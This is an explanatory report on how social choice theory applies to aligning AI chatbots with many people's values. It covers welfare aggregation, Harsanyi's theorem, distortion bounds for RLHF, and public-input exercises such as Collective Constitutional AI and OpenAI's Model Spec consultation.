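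A personalised chatbot may also tell people mostly what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that some have called for limits on personalisation because it could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Someone who wants a chatbot to argue her side on abortion would never have to read a good argument against it. The groups that most want to avoid opposing arguments would be the easiest to satisfy, even though they may need those arguments most.

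Models for small groups are also easier to take over. If a group's model depends on 50 raters, 26 coordinated newcomers could outvote the rest by replacing existing raters, but they would hardly affect a model trained on 10,000. An and Du say it is still an open problem to protect minority values without unstable personalisation or targeted manipulation.

Some rules must apply to everyone. For example, a chatbot should not help any user make a weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. The developer therefore has to choose a common set of rules before personalising anything else, and people will disagree about how strict those rules should be. If three groups rank strict, moderate and minimal rules as in the three-group example, the majorities form a cycle, and the developer can't resolve it by giving each group what it wants.

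## What changes if welfare is added up instead of votes counted?

Votes leave out how much each outcome matters to people, and so do lotteries computed from votes. Welfare aggregation uses that information. Suppose each person in the three-group example gives every answer a value between 0 and 1:

| | 30 people | 45 people | 25 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (take a stance) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
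| B (set out both sides) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| C (decline) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.805 |

C has the highest average. The 25 like silence best, the 45 like it almost as much as their favourite, and the 30 don't mind it much. The pairwise majorities still form a cycle, but the averages cannot form one, because each answer has only one average.

If the 45 valued silence at 0.1 instead of 0.9, C's average would drop to 0.445 and B would win with 0.63. Nobody's ranking would change, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike, and it will fail to pick the option with the highest average in at least one of them. A would come first, with an average of 0.93, if the 45 and the 25 both valued a stance at 0.9.

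### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up welfare comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility. This means that we can give each outcome a number so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average number.
- Society's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility too.
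- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + a constant

The proof has three steps.

1. Describe each lottery by a list of everyone's utilities for it. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. W therefore depends only on the list.
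2. Toss a coin to choose between two lotteries. Each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and so is society's. The same holds for any other odds.
3. W therefore takes a mixture of two lists to the same mixture of their two values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this for every mixture. A curved function, such as a product, would give a different value at the halfway point.

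Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about society's preferences. Suppose two people want the same kidney and would benefit equally. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but an equally weighted sum of their welfare is the same either way. The sum for a lottery is an average of the sums for its outcomes, so it can't be higher than the sum for the best single option. A chatbot that maximises such a sum therefore has no reason to randomise its answers, except to break a tie.

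Harsanyi's theorem shows that society's ranking must have the form of a sum of people's utilities, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether those utilities measure welfare. The utilities summarise how people choose between gambles, so a person who dislikes risk can have the same well-being as one who enjoys it but very different utilities.

### The theorem does not fix the weights

The three premises allow any weights, including negative ones. A society that wanted whatever Alice wanted least would satisfy them. Unanimity removes the need for negative weights, but it still allows Alice to have a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which makes her a dictator. We could also require society to prefer any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. If people's utilities vary independently, everyone's weight must then be above zero, but Alice's could still be a million times larger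 than anyone else's.

Harsanyi's theorem allows many weighted sums because it applies to one fixed set of individual preferences, and the weights can change when people's preferences change. Arrow asked for a rule that covers many profiles and meets independence, which forces one person to have all the weight. Bossert and Weymark showed that expected-utility preferences don't avoid this result.

Equal weights are the obvious way to exclude a dictator, but they are meaningful only once we fix the scale of each person's utilities. If we double Alice's utilities and halve her weight, the weighted sum W stays the same.

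### Weights that shift when beliefs differ

Harsanyi's lotteries have odds that everyone accepts. In 2017 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell studied an AI system that acts over time for several people who disagree about the odds. They called a policy efficient if no change would make one person better off without making another worse off, with each person judging by their own beliefs. They proved that an efficient policy generally cannot keep the weights on people's welfare fixed, and has to move weight towards the people whose beliefs better predict what the system observes.

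Efficiency still requires maximising a weighted sum, but each person's expected utility now uses their own probabilities. Once the system has observed something, only the futures that contain that observation matter. Person i's share of the sum for those futures includes the probability that person i gave to the observation, so

new weight of i is proportional to (old weight of i) × (probability i gave to the observation)

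Suppose two charities jointly fund a chatbot and start with equal weights. Each day, the first puts the chance that most users will welcome blunt answers at 80%, and the second puts it at 20%. Each day that most users do welcome them, the first charity's weight relative to the second's quadruples. After three such days in a row, the ratio is 64 to 1. Even if the first charity had started with 1% of the weight, four such days in a row would raise its share to 72%.

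Both charities prefer this arrangement at the outset because each expects its own forecasts to be more accurate. In effect, they are betting control of the chatbot on those forecasts. If the loser wanted a kind chatbot and the winner a frank one, the chatbot will be frank because the winner forecast better, not because frankness matters more. A group that predicts well could gain nearly all the weight this way, however small it was.

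We can avoid this by rejecting agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. Two men might both want to fight a duel because each is sure he would win, but their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that unanimity should count only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society can then keep the weights on people's utilities fixed and average their beliefs separately.

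### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

In the earlier case where the 45 value silence at 0.1, B wins. If the 25 care twice as much about the whole matter as we assumed, doubling their values raises C's average to 0.695, so C beats B. The 25 would still make the same choices among answers or lotteries, so we cannot learn from their behaviour which scale is right.

Sen proved in 1970 that measuring utility does not avoid Arrow's result if we cannot compare utility between people. Suppose Alice values A and B at 1 and 0.6 in one population, and at 0.3 and 0.2 in another. If her numbers cannot be compared with anyone else's, we can rescale them without changing the collective ranking. Multiplying the first pair by 0.25 and adding 0.05 gives the second. If everyone ranks A and B the same way in both populations, we can do this for each person, so that the two populations have identical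 numbers for A and B. By independence, they must then have the same collective ranking of A and B. That ranking therefore depends only on how each person ranks the two, and Arrow's theorem shows that such a rule must have a dictator.

Comparisons between people change this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any one of three kinds is enough:

- If we can compare gains and losses ("this helps Alice twice as much as it hurts Bob"), we can add up welfare.
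- If we can compare levels ("Alice is worse off than Bob"), we can rank options by how the worst-off person does.
- If we can tell whether each person is above or below some fixed line, we can choose the option that leaves the fewest people below it. In the version that avoids Arrow's result, one fixed person breaks ties.

Adding up welfare means comparing it between people, and whether that makes sense depends on what welfare is. Pleasure is hard to compare because only the person feeling it has access to it. If welfare means getting what you want, we could score everyone's favourite outcome 1 and their least favourite 0, but then someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar count as equally well off when each gets what they want. Someone who cares only a little about a chatbot's manners would also count the same as someone whom a bad answer would deeply hurt. Things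 such as income or access to information are easier to compare, but a developer who compares those is no longer measuring what people themselves prefer.

### Sums, products and the worst-off

Once comparisons are possible, developers still have to decide how much extra weight the badly off should get. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* uses a formula that covers most of the choices. With n people, welfare is

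W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

When q is 1, the power mean of people's utilities is their average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As q approaches 0, it becomes the nth root of the product of all n people's utilities, and as q falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. Values of q between 0 and 1 give prioritarianism, which still adds up benefits but gives them more weight when they go to people who have less.

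Halpern and colleagues give an example where comparing answers by the sum of people's utilities and by the product leads to different results. One answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

In the three-group example, suppose the 45 value silence at 0.1 and the 25 value a balanced answer at 0.05 instead of 0:

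| Objective | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 0.325 | 0.643 | 0.445 | B |
| Product (q = 0) | 0 | 0.406 | 0.288 | B |
| q = −1 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.187 | C |
| Worst-off | 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 | C |

The winner changes when q is slightly below −0.75, and no fact about the 100 people settles whether that is too low. The product is also very sensitive to values near zero. If the 25 value B at 0, B's product is 0 and C wins, however much the other 75 people like B. Adding 1 to everybody's values would reverse that result, so the product, unlike a sum, needs a meaningful zero point.

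Ranking options by how the worst-off fare lets whoever is worst off decide. In the table, C wins because its worst-off group gets 0.1 and B's gets 0.05, although 75 of the 100 people prefer B. The same rule ranks giving everyone 0.10 above giving a million people 1 each and one person 0.09. The worst-off person is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because who is worst off depends on the options and on everyone's values. But anyone who can convincingly claim to be the most miserable gets to choose, which gives people a strong reason to exaggerate.

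It is hard to find a simple, consistent compromise between maximizing total welfare and favoring the worst-off. A 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that we can compare both levels and gains of welfare. It keeps Arrow's main conditions and adds that the rule must treat people alike, ignore people who are indifferent between all the options, and not always side with those who will be best off whichever option is chosen. Every rule that meets these conditions either ranks options by total welfare, except perhaps when totals tie, or ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the second-worst-off, and so on. Multiplying people's welfare fails because it requires a zero point.

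### What comparisons reveal about welfare

The pairwise choices that RLHF collects reveal only part of what a welfare calculation needs.

Suppose people's values lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own values:

P(the person prefers y to z) = σ(β(u(y) − u(z)))

Here β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If β is 5, someone who values y at 1 and z at 0 picks y 99.3% of the time, and someone who values y only 0.1 above z picks it 62% of the time. The first person's gap in value is ten times as large, but their rate of picking y is only about four times as far above 50%, because it cannot exceed 100%.

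Now suppose that about 19.9% of the population values answer X at 1 and Y at 0, while the rest value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. That share is chosen so that the comparisons split exactly evenly, but X's average value is 0.20 and Y's is 0.08. If the two answers are swapped, the comparisons still split evenly, but Y has the higher average. A developer who sees only the split cannot tell these populations apart, however many comparisons there are. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any model of choice in which the probability does not rise linearly with the difference in value.

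### Distortion

A developer can still use distortion to measure how bad the result might be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the rule can lose half the available welfare. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006 for elections in which voters always rank options by their true values. Borda has infinite distortion in that setting.

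Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to RLHF. They used the noisy model of choice above, with a different set of values for each person. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data. Their proof extends the example of X and Y. A minority loves one special answer, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. The sizes of the two groups make every comparison an even split, so a rule can only guess which answer is special. With many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

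The maximal lottery, which Nash learning aims for, achieves exactly D. The proof is short. The S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, which gives, for any two values u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − kv), where k = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The maximal lottery wins at least half the votes against any other lottery, including the one with the highest average utility. Let W be the average utility of the maximal lottery and W* the highest possible. Averaging the inequality over people and answers gives 0 ≤ W/4 − kW*, so W*/W is at most 1/(4k) = D.

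Reward training does less well, because without a limit on how far the chatbot can move, it picks the Borda winner. Borda compares each answer with the average opponent instead of directly with the best answer. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice, and it gives an upper limit of D². Gölz and colleagues also showed that for large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, or twice the best possible. The formulas give these figures:

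| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | D (maximal lottery) | D² (upper limit for Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Welfare is harder to maximise when people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better of two answers doesn't show how much better it is, whereas someone who wavers between them shows that they are close in value. Noisier choices (lower β) do require more data, though, since they increase the error from a limited sample.

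These are worst cases, so a rule with a better guarantee can still do worse on a particular population. Suppose people in the three-group example always choose what they value more, and the 45 value silence at 0.9. The best answer is then 1.28 times as good as Borda's choice, B, which has an average value of 0.63, and 1.63 times as good as the maximal lottery, which averages 0.495. If the 45 value silence at 0.1, Borda picks the best answer and the lottery again does worse.

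The gap between the methods widens when training has to keep the chatbot close to its starting model. Nash learning keeps the guarantee of D, measured against the best chatbot within the same limit, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone loves c, likes a slightly and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Most comparisons involve c, and the minority's votes give b a slightly better record against c than a has, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model almost never gives c, training can only shift it between a and b, so it moves to b, which almost nobody wants.

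This example depends on comparing answers in very different proportions from those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how well RLHF does when the proportions match, as they roughly would if the developer sampled answers from that model. Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 follow-up whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the exponential result may not be typical.

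A good average can also hide a bad result for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider chatbots that know something about their users and can answer different groups differently. A user may belong to several groups, such as parents and coffee experts, but can receive only one mix of answers. Their method learns from one comparison per user. With enough data, it guarantees a distortion of at most D for every group on a list chosen in advance, relative to the best single mix for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

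The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. The method learned only from simulated choices and group membership. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, which raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and they treated a rating of 4 from one person as equal to a 4 from another. Coffee is also an easy case in one respect, because people generally don't care what strangers drink.

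### Asking each person more than one question

When developers pool comparisons without recording who made them, they lose information that could be easy to keep. Suppose everybody in one population is indifferent between two answers, while in another, half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Both populations split 50–50 if each person chooses once. But if each person chooses twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong views will almost always repeat their choice. With a β of 5 and a gap in value of 1, the two choices of a person with strong views will match 98.7% of the time.

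In practice, people remember what they chose, so researchers ask about different pairs of answers and assume that the answers share features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models each person's utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest total welfare, but not to find how unequally that welfare is spread. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people also say how strongly they prefer their choice, are enough to find the whole distribution of people's weights, and therefore the spread of welfare. A developer could then maximise the product of people's utilities or protect the worst-off instead of maximising the sum.

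The claim about total welfare relies on an assumption that fails in the example of X and Y, where no amount of data was enough. Suppose every person's weights have the same overall size, and the answers in each pair differ in a random direction. On average, the gap between a person's chosen and rejected answers then points in the direction of that person's weights, so averaging the gaps over everyone gives the direction of the average weights. But assuming that everyone's weights have the same size amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally, which fixes in advance how people's preferences compare. In the example, the fifth who love X care ten times as much as the others.

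Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal much more than asking them to choose between two, again under suitable assumptions. They also report that response times are informative, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. But a rater may also be slow because the answers are long.

### Maximising welfare in "impact space"

Even if developers knew each person's weights, they would still have to find the chatbot that maximises welfare, which is hard because a model's behaviour depends on its parameters in a complicated way. In August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* showed how to simplify the problem when utilities are weighted sums of features.

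The paper describes a model by its impact, the amount of each feature it delivers compared with a model that chooses between answers by tossing a coin. A person's welfare is their weight on each feature times the amount delivered, added up over the features. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so maximising a weighted sum of welfare means finding the point furthest in the direction of the weighted average of everyone's feature weights.

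The three-group example works with two features, covering both sides and staying silent. As before, B has only the first, C has only the second, and A has neither. These weights produce the same rankings as the values at the start of this section but are on a different scale. Suppose the chatbot has to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A equally often:

| Group | Weight on covering both sides | Weight on silence | Gain over tossing a coin |
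|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |
| 45 people | 2 | 1 | +0.67 |
| 25 people | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.10 | +0.12 |

The average weights give B a score of 0.35, C a score of 0.10 and A a score of 0. The best chatbot therefore picks B whenever it can, and C over A. Compared with a coin toss, it covers both sides a third of a unit more and is silent just as often. It raises average welfare, but 55 of the 100 people would have been better off with the coin toss.

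The same framework lets a developer maximise the sum while limiting how much any person or group may lose, and protecting the worst-off is a special case. In this example, a strict limit greatly reduces the average gain. The three groups' weights on each feature add up to zero, so their gains do too, and any benefit to one group harms another. If no group may lose anything, the developer has to keep tossing the coin. If each group may lose up to 0.1, the best result gives the 45 a gain of 0.2 and the other two groups a loss of 0.1 each, and the average gain falls from 0.12 to 0.035.

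The paper cites Harsanyi to justify maximising a weighted sum, so its method also needs somebody to supply the weights and a common scale. The optimum usually lies at a corner of the convex shape, which a model can approach only by making its choices increasingly certain, as in preference collapse. The shape also depends on the list of features. If the list left out something people care about, such as whether an answer is true, the method would find the best chatbot for a population that did not care about it.

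## What happened when the public was asked to set AI values?

A developer who wants the public to set a model's values has to recruit people, write the questions, choose a rule for combining the answers and turn the result into something a model can learn. Several research groups and companies have tried this since 2018.

### Votes from the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors judged what a self-driving car should do when somebody is certain to die. They chose between two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing pedestrians crossing against the light. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to build a procedure for deciding new cases.

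These voters chose to take part without being recruited. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the website, reported that most users were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

The procedure has three steps:

1. It estimates from each visitor's choices (about 14 per person) how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children who die.
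2. It averages these weights over all the visitors.
3. When a new dilemma comes up, it uses the averaged weights to predict how people would rank the outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule in the last step makes little difference, because Borda, Copeland and many other rules all pick the outcome with the highest average score. The rules agree because averaging has already removed the disagreements. In the three-group example, the average weights were 0.35 on covering both sides and 0.10 on silence, which rank the options B, C, A, so the cycle disappears before anyone applies a voting rule. The procedure is therefore closer to adding up welfare than to voting, and it needs a common scale for people's weights. It measures each person's weights relative to how erratically they choose, so someone who answers consistently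 counts for more.

The averaged model nearly always agreed with a direct count of the simulated voters' preferences. However, its weights depend on the features that the website's designers chose to vary, which included the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status. A German government commission had concluded in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex. No carmaker is known to have used the system, and Noothigattu and colleagues didn't present it as a finished solution.

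### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public for general principles instead of judgments on particular cases. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they trained a language model on these principles. They believe it was the first model fine-tuned on principles that the public had chosen together.

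A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matching the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on the constitution (the written list of principles) that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants could submit their own statements after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

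The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing the constitution would not enable the model to report anything.

To choose among the 275, the organisers did not simply count votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and gave each statement a score:

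score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores only 0.475, however small the second group is. The organisers accepted statements scoring at least 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in both groups, or 72% in one if everybody in the other agrees. They chose this cutoff because it let in 95 distinct ideas from the public, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, and they wanted constitutions of similar length so that training would work equally well on both. The median score was 0.70, so a slightly lower cutoff would have let in many more statements.

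A rule like this tends to leave out contested questions. Suppose the 100 people in the three-group example vote on whether a chatbot should take a stance on abortion, set out both sides or decline, and each person agrees with every option except their last choice. A simple majority threshold would accept all three statements, with 55, 75 and 70 votes, although they contradict each other. The Polis score would reject all three, because none would score above 0.65 whichever two groups Polis merged. The constitution would then not address the question, and the model would have to answer it using principles that people had agreed to for other reasons.

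*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. The threshold for adopting a principle was much higher than a majority, but the objection still applies to the minority who disagreed.

The organisers also edited the statements that passed. They merged similar ones so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, so participants never voted on some of the final wording. They also reworded every statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This subtly changes the meaning, since someone can want a chatbot to be respectful without always wanting the most respectful answer.

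Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating from people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating from people | 0 | 22 |

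The ratings are Elo scores, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. With a 22-point gap, raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. This gap is weak evidence for either model, because Huang and colleagues describe it as only just significant, and their table labels the measure "harmfulness" while their text calls it "harmlessness".

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. But its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as the public's emphasis on impartiality would suggest. People who hold strong views may still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, so a model that follows their principles can give answers less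 like their own.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether the model follows its constitution. They also gave every principle equal importance and left the model to settle conflicts between them.

The public model was a research model, but Anthropic also used one idea from the research in a product. In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respect for disability rights.

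### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI asked people about AI answers and used their responses to infer changes to its written rules. Before a larger exercise in August 2025, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that these pilots informed some changes to the rules.

According to OpenAI, about a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each ranked answers to 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI picked because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers to represent different realistic opinions and added a fourth from its GPT-4o model.

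To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by applying the document. It then used two methods to draft changes. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response by hand would not work with many more participants.

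The automated method also contains a voting rule. If agreement means the share of answer pairs that two rankings order the same way, then a proposal scores best when it produces the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the participants, which is Kemeny's rule. In the three-group example, it picks B, C, A, which matches 190 of the 300 individual pairwise judgements, more than any other ranking does.

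OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants disagreed with the document most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an unsigned news summary, reports that OpenAI rejected a change on tailored political content and postponed one on erotica. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. This is a reasonable concern, since a person rating one campaign message has no reason to think about millions of them. But OpenAI didn't raise it with the participants to see whether they would change their minds.

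OpenAI said that the changes it adopted would appear in the next version of the Model Spec, which it uses to train and evaluate its models. The exercise could therefore influence a widely used chatbot more directly than Collective Constitutional AI could. However, OpenAI did not measure how the changes affected a model's behaviour.

### Writing statements for a group

Polis participants could write their own statements, but these still competed with each other as written. Language models can write new statements that combine what people have said.

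In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed a way to write a short list of statements that represents a whole population. OpenAI funded their team and nine others in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. People describe their views in their own words. A language model then predicts how much a given person would like a given statement, and writes the statement that a group of a given size would like best.

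Suppose we want four statements to represent 100 people. Each statement should then represent 25 of them, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the statement that makes the 25th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible.
2. Assign it to the 25 people who like it most, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the people who are left until there are four statements.

This guarantees a form of proportional representation called balanced justified representation. If 25 or more people all rate their assigned statements below a certain level, there is no other statement that all of them would rate at or above that level.

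Suppose there were such a group, whose members all rated another statement at 0.8 or more but their own statements below 0.8. The whole group was still present at the start of the round in which its first member was set aside, so the other statement was available and would have satisfied 25 people to at least 0.8. The procedure chose the best statement by this measure, so the 25 people it set aside must all rate the chosen statement at 0.8 or more. One of them belongs to the group, which is a contradiction.

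The number of statements matters a great deal. Take the values that the three groups gave the answers when we compared welfare sums, with the 45 valuing silence at 0.9, and allow only A, B and C as statements:

| Statements allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | C |
| 2 | C and B |
| 4 | A, C, and B twice |

With four statements, every group's favourite is on the list. With two, the 30 people who want a stance don't get one, because a group needs 50 people to claim a statement. With only one, the procedure picks the option that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. A chatbot that needs a single default answer is in the one-statement case, so proportionality is more useful for reporting what people think than for choosing a default.

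The guarantee also assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly. Fish, Gölz and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on a survey about how much chatbots should personalise their answers. They asked 100 people how well the five resulting statements represented them, and the great majority were satisfied.

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI system for finding one statement that a small group can support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many candidate statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members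 then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to revise it.

The Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it compares chains of majorities by their weakest link. In the three-group example, A beats B directly with 55 votes. But B beats C with 75 and C beats A with 70, so B has a chain to A whose weakest link is 70. Since 70 is more than 55, B ranks ahead of A. B also ranks ahead of C by the same method, so B wins.

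The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. The statements gave weight to minority criticism while still following the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly, whose members were representative of the UK population, produced similar results.

These experiments concerned British politics, and nobody used the statements to train a chatbot. The method could produce principles for a chatbot, but it picks the winning draft using a model's predictions of how people would vote. If the model predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others', those people have less say over which draft they see.

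### What companies did in 2026

The new company documents of 2026 relied more on staff and experts. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude in January. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the reviewers numbered more than a dozen and included a law professor and a law lecturer from Harvard, a Californian judge and a Vatican official. One of them, Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not claim the document draws its authority from the people it governs, as a national constitution does.

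On 14 September, Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" that rejects welfare or legal personhood for AI systems, while Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Choosing principles also doesn't settle how a model will behave. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100% of the time.

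OpenAI continued to collect public views, as in Hitzig and colleagues' *CoVal*, and says it is investing in collective alignment. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers have explored ways to democratise alignment but have not meaningfully adopted them.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would pick three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. A government agency would check the submissions for gaps and undue risks. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Because the council would not write the constitutions itself, the outcome would depend heavily on who had the resources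 to submit a good one.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for countries that build their own models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens and a committee would keep revising the constitution, and the committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. It would mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable part of society and concerns values, not facts. Contested provisions would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, and the committee would write both so that the minority's doesn't lose simply because it is badly drafted.

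This would record the disagreement in the three-group example without resolving it. Beltoft and colleagues let the developer or deployer decide how the model handles a contested provision. The model could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the majority's version, or abstain and refer the matter to a person. For the abortion question, presenting the range is option B and abstaining is close to option C, so the developer or deployer would be making the choice that the three groups disagreed about.

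Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens had bad intentions, but the simulation assumed that well-intentioned people held 75% of the committee's seats. The constitution's safety therefore depends heavily on how a country would choose the committee.

### How much agreement the exercises found

The exercises reported a lot of agreement, but they measured different things:

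| Exercise | Finding | What people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Typical statement split about 87 to 13 | A general principle |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 80% | A model's reading of OpenAI's rules |
| Generative social choice | 93 of 100 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented | A list of five different statements |
| Habermas Machine | Agreement rose by about 8 percentage points | Other members of a small group |

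The figure for Collective Constitutional AI comes from the median of Huang and colleagues' polarisation index, and assumes that nobody passed on a statement. They take the result as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divisions. But, as they acknowledge, people can agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful and still disagree about what it should tell someone who asks about abortion. The organisers also removed hateful and badly phrased statements, which may have made opinion look more uniform than it was.

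An average can also hide disagreement. In the three-group example, a model that ranked the answers B, C, A would agree with the public on 63% of pairs. It would match the 45 people who share that ranking on every pair, but the other 55 on only one pair in three. OpenAI's 80% is higher, but it doesn't show whether everyone agreed on most pairs or a minority disagreed on nearly all of them. The figure probably counts pairs, in which case a random ranking would score 50% on average.

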